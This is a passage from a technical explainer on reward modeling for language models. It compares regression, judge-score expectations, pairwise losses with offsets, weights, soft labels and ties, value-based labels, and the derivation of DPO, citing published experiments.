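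Another version of the loss uses a separate yes/no prediction for whether the answer is better than a 1, better than a 2, and so on. If an answer is rated 5, predicting a 1 gets all four of these wrong, while predicting a 4 gets one wrong. With a two-level scale, the method becomes an ordinary classifier for thumbs up and thumbs down. Methods such as KTO and BCO use this kind of label to train a policy without a reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their losses on graded comparisons, so their results don't establish how much ordinal regression improves on squared error for single ratings.

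### Reading a score from a model judge

A language model used as a judge gives a probability to every token it might write next, including each possible score. Suppose that, for one answer, it gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. The expected value of the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. If another answer has probabilities of 0.9 on "4" and 0.1 on "3", its expected value is 3.9. The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but the expected value separates them. Lee and colleagues used the expected value for the direct rewards in their summarization experiment.

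*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings using four judge models and two collections of answer pairs with known preferences. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges rated single answers from 1 to 9 without giving explanations, using the expected value raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

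Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The two answers' most likely scores were equal in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and in those pairs the expected value picked the right answer about 70% of the time. Ties were still common with 99 possible scores instead of 9, at 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, presumably because the models tend to give a few familiar numbers.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring often lowered accuracy. For Llama, accuracy with the expected value fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Once a judge has written an explanation, it tends to put nearly all its probability on the score that the explanation supports. The spread of GPT-4o's scores shrank by more than half, so the expected value added little information. The explanations were brief and came from models with no special training as judges, so the result may not apply to judges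 trained to reason.

Developers can also train the score probabilities themselves. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses pairs to maximise the probability that a score drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. For the two answers above, this probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, since a tie doesn't count as a win. With the trained models, using the most likely score instead of the expected value lowered benchmark results by 8.7% to 17.5%, again mostly because of ties.

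### Averaging several written evaluations

When a judge gives one score per written explanation, a developer can recover the spread of its scores by having it write several explanations. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. The judge reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes down the principles that matter for that prompt, criticises each answer and gives each a whole number from 1 to 10. It repeats this process k times with the answers in shuffled order, and each answer's final reward is the sum of its k scores. Averaging the scores would rank the answers in the same order. A single evaluation allows only ten different rewards, but eight evaluations allow totals from 8 to 80, so answers that usually get the same score can still get different totals.

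Liu and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning. An evaluation earned +1 if it gave the best answer the strictly highest score, or matched the label when there was only one answer, and −1 otherwise. They also trained a second model to predict which evaluations were sound, and summed only the better half. These are the average results on four sets of reward-model tests:

| Evaluations sampled | All summed | Better half summed |
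|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the gain came by the eighth evaluation, and part of it only made up for the randomness of sampling. When the judge wrote a single evaluation by taking the most likely token at every step, it scored 69.9%. Using 32 unfiltered evaluations improved on that by just 1.1 points, which is less than the filter added.

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same base model, using compatible data. It averaged 68.6%. It did better than the judge on questions with a checkable answer, at 66.7% against 59.8% for one evaluation, but worse on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, at 57.9% against 69.0%.

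DeepSeek-GRM sees all the candidate answers at once, so the score of one can depend on which others are present. Its successor *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer alone but learns from pairs. For each pair, the judge writes several evaluations of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one. In one variant, the reward for evaluating the chosen answer is the share of the rejected answer's scores that the evaluation's score exceeds, and the reward for evaluating the rejected answer is the share of the chosen answer's scores that it falls below. Suppose the chosen answer gets 7 and 8 and the rejected answer gets 6 and 7. The evaluation that gave 8 earns 1 and the one that gave the chosen answer 7 earns 0.5, so training favours the reasoning that led to 8. Song, Xie and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.8% over earlier judges that score answers singly.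 The method also takes less computation than comparing every pair, since 16 answers need 16 evaluations instead of 120 comparisons. They trained it only on pairs where annotators had a clear preference, so it is unclear how well it separates close answers.

Written evaluations still take far more compute than one pass through a scalar reward model, and other methods from 2026 are designed to use fewer of them. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scalar scoring and slow written scoring in one model. Using a larger judge does not fix unstable scores. In *RMGAP* (2026), the best scalar reward model had 8 billion parameters and a pairwise accuracy of roughly 70%. A 235-billion-parameter model prompted to score whole lists of answers had about the same accuracy, but its ranking consistency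 was 16%, compared with 58% for the scalar model. Larger models weren't more consistent when scoring answers one at a time either.

### Why one 4 may not equal another

Two people can rank four answers in the same order and still rate them differently. For example, one might give 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the other 5, 3, 3 and 1. A regression model trained on both sets will predict ratings in between. If each person rated answers to different prompts, the difference would affect the policy, because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective depends on the gaps between rewards. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, it would produce the best answer about 7 times as often as the worst on the first person's prompts, and about 55 times as often on the second's.

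The usual fix is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Both sets above then become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This works only if the two people rated answers of similar quality. If the second person really was given worse answers, standardising erases that difference. It also doesn't work for someone who rates everything 5, since there is no spread to rescale, and it doesn't correct unequal steps within a person's scale.

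Collecting and filtering ratings more carefully also helps. In HelpSteer2, the first ratings of helpfulness had an agreement of 0.47 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines, had each annotator rate both answers to a prompt in sequence, and kept the three ratings that agreed most. After they also dropped responses on which annotators still differed widely, agreement reached 0.79, but they had discarded about half of all the ratings. Some of those ratings may have reflected honest disagreement rather than carelessness.

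None of these steps helps when most answers score near the top of the scale, because small differences between raters then outweigh the differences between answers. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4 because nearly all modern models write coherently, and agreement on coherence reached only 0.43 even after filtering.

Ratings also depend on the prompt. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues, one advantage of regression is that a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another, which Bradley–Terry scores don't guarantee. The regression loss does set the level of the scores for each prompt, but it takes that level from the raters, whose standards may vary. A rater may give a 4 to a passable proof because the problem was hard, and a 4 to an excellent summary because summaries are easy. Subtracting each prompt's average rating would remove this effect, but it would also remove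 the information that every answer to a prompt was bad.

Model judges also need fixed reference points for their scores, especially when they learn from pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes training that pushes the scores of chosen answers toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1, even if both answers are good. To correct this, the researchers label answers as good, normal or bad and steer their scores toward 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. With a 32-billion-parameter model, these labels reduced the average gap between the judge's confidence and its actual accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. They did not improve ranking accuracy, which averaged 73.9% across four benchmarks, down from 74.2%. The researchers attribute this to noise in the labels, most of which came from an AI model with light human correction.

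### What disappears when ratings become pairs

Many training methods accept only pairs, so developers often convert ratings into pairs by labeling the higher-rated answer "chosen". The four answers rated 5, 4, 4 and 1 form six possible pairs. A beats B, C and D, and B and C each beat D, which gives five usable pairs. The conversion drops the pair of B and C because their ratings are equal, although the judge preferred B when comparing them directly. It also discards the size of each difference, so A's four-point lead over D gets the same label as its one-point lead over B.

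To train a policy with DPO, Wang, Dong and colleagues converted the roughly 10,100 rated pairs in their training set into preferences and discarded those with equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221. Many of the discarded pairs were not real ties. Annotators had also compared the two answers to each prompt directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who released these comparisons, found that annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the equally rated pairs. Conversely, 7.4% of the pairs had different ratings but no overall preference. In early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on converted ratings did relatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to people judging differently when they rate than when they compare. Regression on the ratings themselves did about as well as training on direct comparisons, so the ratings were not inferior data.

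Comparing answers by the expected value of a judge's rating avoids nearly all ties, but a gap of 0.01 then produces the same "chosen" label as a gap of 4. A developer can require a minimum gap, which discards more pairs.

### Pairwise judges and irrelevant style

Comparing answers directly recovers subtle differences, but a judge may respond to the wrong ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Each judge either compared two answers, in both orders and with ties allowed, or rated one answer at a time from 1 to 7. Each rating was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

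In the first test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could check. Both answers in a pair followed all the instructions, but one had a more assertive, wordy or flattering style, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges reached a tie in 85% to 93% of cases when they rated each answer on its own, and in 2% to 7% when they compared the two directly.

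The second test used ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for evaluating chatbots. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its content, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly and 9% when it rated each one separately. The figures were similar for all three styles and all four judges, including the larger ones.

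Both tests favor ratings, because even a useless judge that gave every answer a 6 would always tie and never flip. A further test partly addresses this objection by pairing an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually identified the better answer when the style was left unchanged. When the worse answer was made more assertive, comparisons lost much of their accuracy, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

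A policy trained on such comparisons could therefore earn reward by sounding confident. Tripathi and colleagues showed a similar effect in a ranking of chatbots. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in the ranking if judges compared answers, and less if judges rated each answer on its own. But they did not train a policy, and the judges did not write out their reasoning before deciding.

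Comparisons can also contradict one another, as when a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. On a public dataset, this happened in 10.8% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Pairs made from ratings can't contradict one another this way, because numbers always have an order.

Despite these weaknesses, some judges are more accurate when they compare answers than when they rate them. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o scored 90.5% on RewardBench when it compared two answers and 88.0% when it rated them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with ratings, scoring 79.3%, compared with at most 74.2% when it chose directly between the two answers.

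## How can a loss carry strong, weak, tied or doubtful preferences?

Judges may think that one answer is far better than the other or only slightly better, that the two are equally good, or that it is hard to tell. The plain Bradley–Terry loss leaves out these distinctions because it uses only which answer they chose.

The strength of a preference is separate from how doubtful it is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, every judge will choose the clean one, but nobody will care much. Ten judges who split seven to three over a political essay may all feel strongly. Disagreement is common. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders differed on about 20–30% of the preference data that Apple sampled, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts.

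### Offsets and weights

Meta's annotators for Llama 2, an open-weight chat model, chose the better of two answers and then graded it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, a grade that also covered "unsure". As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, Meta brought the grade into the reward model's loss by subtracting a number m from the margin Δ:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

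Developers call this the margin loss. Since "margin" already means the difference between the two scores, "offset" is a clearer name for m. For the four grades, Meta tried large offsets (3, 2, 1 and 0) and small ones (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0).

The other simple option is to put the number outside the logarithm, as a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced this version in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and note that it works like sampling strongly preferred pairs more often. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the dataset.

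Suppose the current margin is 1 and the judge's preference has strength 3. The plain loss is 0.31, the offset loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. The offset and weighted losses still change the scores by similar amounts, because the update depends on the slope of the loss, not its value. The table gives the size of that slope at several margins.

| Current margin | Plain loss | Offset of 3 | Weight of 3 |
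|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A weight matters most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and an offset for pairs already in the right order, where it keeps increasing the margin long after the plain loss has nearly stopped widening it.

Offsets therefore widen the gap between scores. If 70% of judges prefer A to B, the plain loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85. If every verdict has an offset of 3, the best margin rises to 3.29, although the judges are as divided as before. A weight of 3 on every verdict leaves the best margin at 0.85. But unequal weights can reverse the order. If seven judges slightly prefer A (weight 1) and three strongly prefer B (weight 3), the weights total 7 for A and 9 for B, so B gets the higher score.

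In Meta's tests, offsets raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with small offsets and 62.9% with large ones. On pairs graded "significantly better", the large offsets raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. But they also split the scores into two clusters at the extremes, which worried the researchers because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Meta dropped the offset for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses, so the remaining grades probably varied less.

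Developers have no principled way to choose these numbers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used weights of 1, 2 and 3. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the developers of the INF-ORM reward model had GPT-4o grade each pair and used weights of 1, 3 and 10. Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither loss comes from a model of how people grade their preferences, so developers have to tune the numbers by hand and retune them whenever the grading scale changes.

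### Soft labels and label smoothing

A soft label replaces "A won" with a probability p that A is better:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; -p \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when the model's predicted probability equals the label. The best margin is therefore log(p/(1−p)), or 0.85 for a label of 0.7. A hard label has p = 1, and no finite margin is best. (IPO, a loss that trains a policy directly, also has a finite target.)

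With several judges per pair, the probability p can be the share who chose A. With a single AI judge, p is the probability it gives to each verdict. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on such probabilities. Apple's researchers converted grades into probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades. These probabilities correspond to margins of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

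Converting grades this way treats a weak preference as a doubtful one. The two answers that differ by a spelling mistake would get a label of 0.65, although nearly every judge would choose the correctly spelled one. That label is wrong as a prediction of what judges will do, but it may still be useful if the developer wants a trivial improvement to earn a small reward.

Label smoothing uses the same p for every pair, whatever the judges thought. Setting p to 0.95, for example, stops the margins from growing past 2.94. Smoothing resembles the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers, but it gives much less protection against a misclick on an easy pair. At a margin of −5, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.94 with smoothing and 0.11 with their allowance.

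Soft labels, which narrow margins, can also work together with offsets, which widen them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports experiments on pairs with strong preferences. Offsets alone added little because the answers in these pairs already differed a lot. Soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and combining them with offsets worked particularly well.

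Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft labels from vote shares with hard labels from the majority vote. These are their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and two of their four datasets:

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote share | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
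| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote share | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

The last column is the Brier score on PPE-P, a second benchmark. This score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Soft labels made the probabilities on PPE-P more accurate, but their effect on RewardBench accuracy depended on the dataset.

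The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues trained a small policy against the MultiPref reward models and measured its quality with a larger reward model. The policy trained on majority-label rewards soon got worse as it exploited errors in the reward model, while the one trained on soft-label rewards maintained its quality for longer. When they used the same reward models only to pick the best of several answers, both reward models did about equally well. Scale may explain some of the difference, because soft labels produce smaller margins and a given KL penalty restrains a policy more when the rewards are smaller.

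Shrinking the margin is also the only way a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement. Two dull but similar answers may split the judges evenly, and so may two very different answers that each have passionate supporters. Both pairs get a margin of zero. A Gaussian reward model instead gives each answer an average score r and a spread s, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

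where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The trouble is that comparisons can't fix the scale. Averages of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 predict that A wins 76% of the time, and so do averages of 3 and 0 with spreads of 3.

Fang and colleagues solve this by labeling individual answers as below a low quality threshold, above a high one, or in between. They prove that the probabilities of these labels determine both the average and the spread. On HelpSteer3, adding labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the Gaussian model's RewardBench accuracy from 78.7% to 83.8%. But the labels also add a strong model's judgments to the training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modeling the spread.

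### Ties

Many developers discard tied pairs. Others count a tie as half a win for each response, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as an earlier solution for chatbot rankings. In a pairwise loss, this is a soft label of 0.5. Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability.

In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α:

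$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. The first formula also appears in the offset loss, with α as the offset. Here it is part of a complete probability model, because tied pairs stay in the data and training moves their margins toward zero.

Davidson's 1970 version keeps the Bradley–Terry odds of A winning rather than B, so A is exp(Δ) times as likely to win as B. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In both versions, ties become rarer as the scores move apart.

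The treatment of ties can change the reward a good deal. Suppose many judges compare A and B, and A wins 40% of the time, B wins 10% and the rest are ties. If the tie parameter is free to fit this pair, the best margins are:

| Treatment of ties | Best margin |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.39 |
| Count each as half a win and half a loss | 0.62 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 0.90 |
| Davidson model | 1.39 |

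If judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties overstates A's advantage. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyzes the bias from measuring preference strength with a model without ties, and proposes a correction.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built both models into DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst versions formed a clear preference pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They set the tie parameters so that evenly matched answers tie half the time.

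Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better translation as the winner, made the translations worse but kept the policy closer to the reference policy. The tie-aware losses also kept the policy closer to it, and their translations were about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in summarization.

The margins on new tied pairs help explain this. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs with β = 0.1, they averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the policy strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations, sometimes the better and sometimes the worse. With the Rao–Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. Chen and colleagues constructed these ties from an automatic score, so the experiment doesn't cover ties people declare because they are tired or unsure.

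Tie-aware losses are still in use. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video that learns from ties as well as clear preferences, because the plain loss often left sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos.

### What grades of preference added in practice

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested several of these losses on one dataset in 2024. For each pair, three to five annotators chose among seven options: response 1 or response 2 was slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

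The annotators' agreement was initially only 0.489, on the same measure as for the HelpSteer2 ratings. As with those ratings, the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and used the rounded average as the label. They then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which brought agreement to 0.878. These included pairs on which two annotators slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. Removing disagreement naturally raises agreement, and the remaining data could be used to test how well losses handle strong and weak preferences, but not doubtful ones.

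They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the 6,766 remaining training pairs, and regression models on the separate helpfulness ratings of the same answers:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Offset | 91.5 |
| Weight | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression, then the weighted loss | 93.7 |

A further adjustment of the weights raised the combined model's score to 94.1, the highest on RewardBench in October 2024. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues concluded that a loss should use all the information in the judgments, including the strength of preference. Their evidence is weak. They evaluated up to four checkpoints of each model on RewardBench and reported the best one, so a difference of about one point is hard to interpret. When they applied the three pairwise losses directly to a policy with DPO, the scores on Arena-Hard,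 a chatbot benchmark, were almost identical (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with error margins of about 3 points).

A newer comparison doesn't confirm the weighted loss's lead. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The combinations of model, dataset and benchmark gave 12 settings. Among the losses with hand-set numbers, the weighted loss had the best average in five settings, the offset loss in four and soft labels in three. The order changed with the base model.

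Afsharrad and colleagues' own method learns the numbers from the data. It uses ordinal regression, which learns thresholds between grades, but applies it to the margin between two answers' scores instead of the score of one answer. With only three grades (win, tie and loss) and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao–Kupper model. The symmetric version had the best average in 7 of the 12 settings. On held-out pairs, it predicted the annotators' grade to within one level 72.5% of the time. When they fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with hand-set numbers, the best result was 48.7%, so those models' margins poorly predicted how strongly people preferred an answer.

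The main comparison omits the plain loss, but a separate test with Llama on HelpSteer2 includes it. The model trained with the plain loss misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, while the model trained with thresholds misranked 282. The average margin on misranked pairs also fell from 3.83 to 0.50, but this improvement is harder to interpret because the method penalizes large thresholds, which tends to keep all the scores small.

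### Asking what an improvement is worth

A weight of 3 for "much better" means one large improvement counts as much as three slight ones. Nobody asked the annotators whether that ratio is right. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that training needs such ratios and that choices between answers can't supply them.

The theorem rests on a simple case. Suppose one model gives a correct answer to a medical question but makes spelling mistakes in an essay, and another writes a clean essay but gives dangerous medical advice. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their choices produce the same dataset, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the spelling. Any algorithm given only this dataset must pick the same model for both, so one developer gets the wrong model, however many choices of this kind the dataset contains.

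The theorem matters only if training has to accept a higher loss on some prompts to lower it on others. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the validation prompts was higher than at the start.

To measure the exchange rates, they asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In a pair valued at 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately. The first amount is almost 50 times the second, while the largest ratio possible on a scale from 1 to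 3 is 3.

For a stated amount w, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; (\Delta - w)^2$$

At a margin of 1 and an amount of 3, the loss is 4, and it falls to zero at a margin of 3. Unlike the offset loss, it also penalizes margins that are too wide. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data and accurate amounts, maximizing the resulting reward selects the model the developer prefers. They also apply the loss directly to a policy, in a variant of DPO called CDPO, and tested it in three ways:

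- In a small experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83%.
- In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the preferences. CDPO learned from the exact score differences and DPO only from their signs. CDPO's answers earned 50% more reward, according to the same reward model.
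- With the real judgments, the two methods favored the better answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO. When each pair counted in proportion to the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of its comparisons and DPO 3.8%.

The small experiment is the most direct evidence, because it measured preferences between whole models. The simulation favored CDPO by giving it noiseless labels of the same quantity that the test measured. With real judgments, CDPO did better than DPO on substantive differences but worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%), as the method intends. But CDPO differs from DPO in both its labels and its loss. Testing a version with squared error and the same amount for every pair would show how much the differences in money amounts contributed.

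One defense of Bradley–Terry is that choices do contain information about strength, since people choose a much better answer more consistently than a slightly better one. Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets compare each pair only once. A reward model can make up for that by generalizing from similar answers, but their other objection is more convincing. Judges will almost always reject spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice alike, so no number of repeated comparisons will reveal that the medical advice matters more. Frequencies measure importance only if judges' errors depend on the stakes in the same way for every prompt.

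They also found that the stated amounts, pooled over all the pairs, don't follow a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the model's logistic assumption applies to the variation in judgments of one pair, not to how large the differences between answers are across a dataset.

Using stated amounts requires its own assumptions. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeler however much they have already spent. The labelers also didn't pay the amounts they named, and people may offer more when they don't have to pay. To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which has the same weakness as standardising ratings. Finally, the labelers were valuing answers to other people's questions. Someone in good health might offer very little for a correct answer about drug doses,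 even if it was worth a great deal to the person who asked.

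## How can comparisons train a model without a reward model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can skip the reward model because the reward can be calculated from the policy. Each reward function has one best policy under the KL-penalised objective, and that policy and the reference policy together determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to rewrite the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the policy's probabilities.

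### From the best policy back to the reward

The derivation starts by solving for the best policy. For a single prompt x, maximising the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a policy π* by tilting the reference policy toward high rewards:

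$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the formula is still useful in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

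$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

With β = 1 and a reference policy that gave each answer a 25% chance, the best policy gave the four answers rated 5, 4, 4 and 1 chances of 57%, 21%, 21% and 1%. Dividing each of these by 25% and taking the logarithm gives 0.82, −0.18, −0.18 and −3.18. Adding log Z, which is 4.18, to each returns the original ratings.

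The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

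The implicit reward of a response replaces the reward model's score. It is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the reference policy. Computing the loss requires the log-probability of each response under both policies. The reference policy never changes, so *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes the reference log-probabilities once, before the first update, and doesn't keep a second model in memory.

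Rafailov and colleagues prove that this rewriting can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. The rewriting also fixes the reward's zero point, which comparisons don't determine. An implicit reward of zero means the policy and the reference policy are equally likely to give the response.

DPO's match with reward modeling doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward have the same best policy whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum. DPO is therefore also limited to one score per response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states this limitation as a requirement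 that the log-odds of the preferences add up to zero around any triangle of three responses. The answers E, F and G, with the same 73% win rate in all three comparisons, break this requirement even though their order is consistent.

### What one update does

Write ρ for the gap between the two log ratios, so that the loss is −log σ(βρ). Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

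A training step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. Both pushes have the same weight, which shrinks as the gap grows, as in a reward model's loss. The reference policy affects the step only through this weight.

The weight is important because a log-probability has no lower limit, so without it training could keep lowering the log-probability of a rejected response forever. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On a summarization task, the resulting model produced a few words followed by "when" repeated dozens of times.

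Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper's experiments, and the log ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference policy to produce the chosen response, and a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The gap ρ is 5, so βρ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The weight is 0.38, compared with 0.50 at the start of training, so DPO still weights this comparison almost as heavily as it did at first.

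To reach a predicted preference of 95%, the gap would have to grow to 29, which would change the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of several trillion. If each response has 300 tokens, changing the probability of every token by only about 5% is enough.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so log ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3. The chosen response can therefore become less likely while the loss falls, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

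DPO also needs a reference policy, ideally the model that wrote the responses people compared. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the missing model.

### When every recorded verdict agrees

If A beats B every time, no finite difference in reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO's optimal policy therefore gives B probability zero, however large the KL penalty's coefficient β is. The penalty affects only how quickly training approaches that policy.

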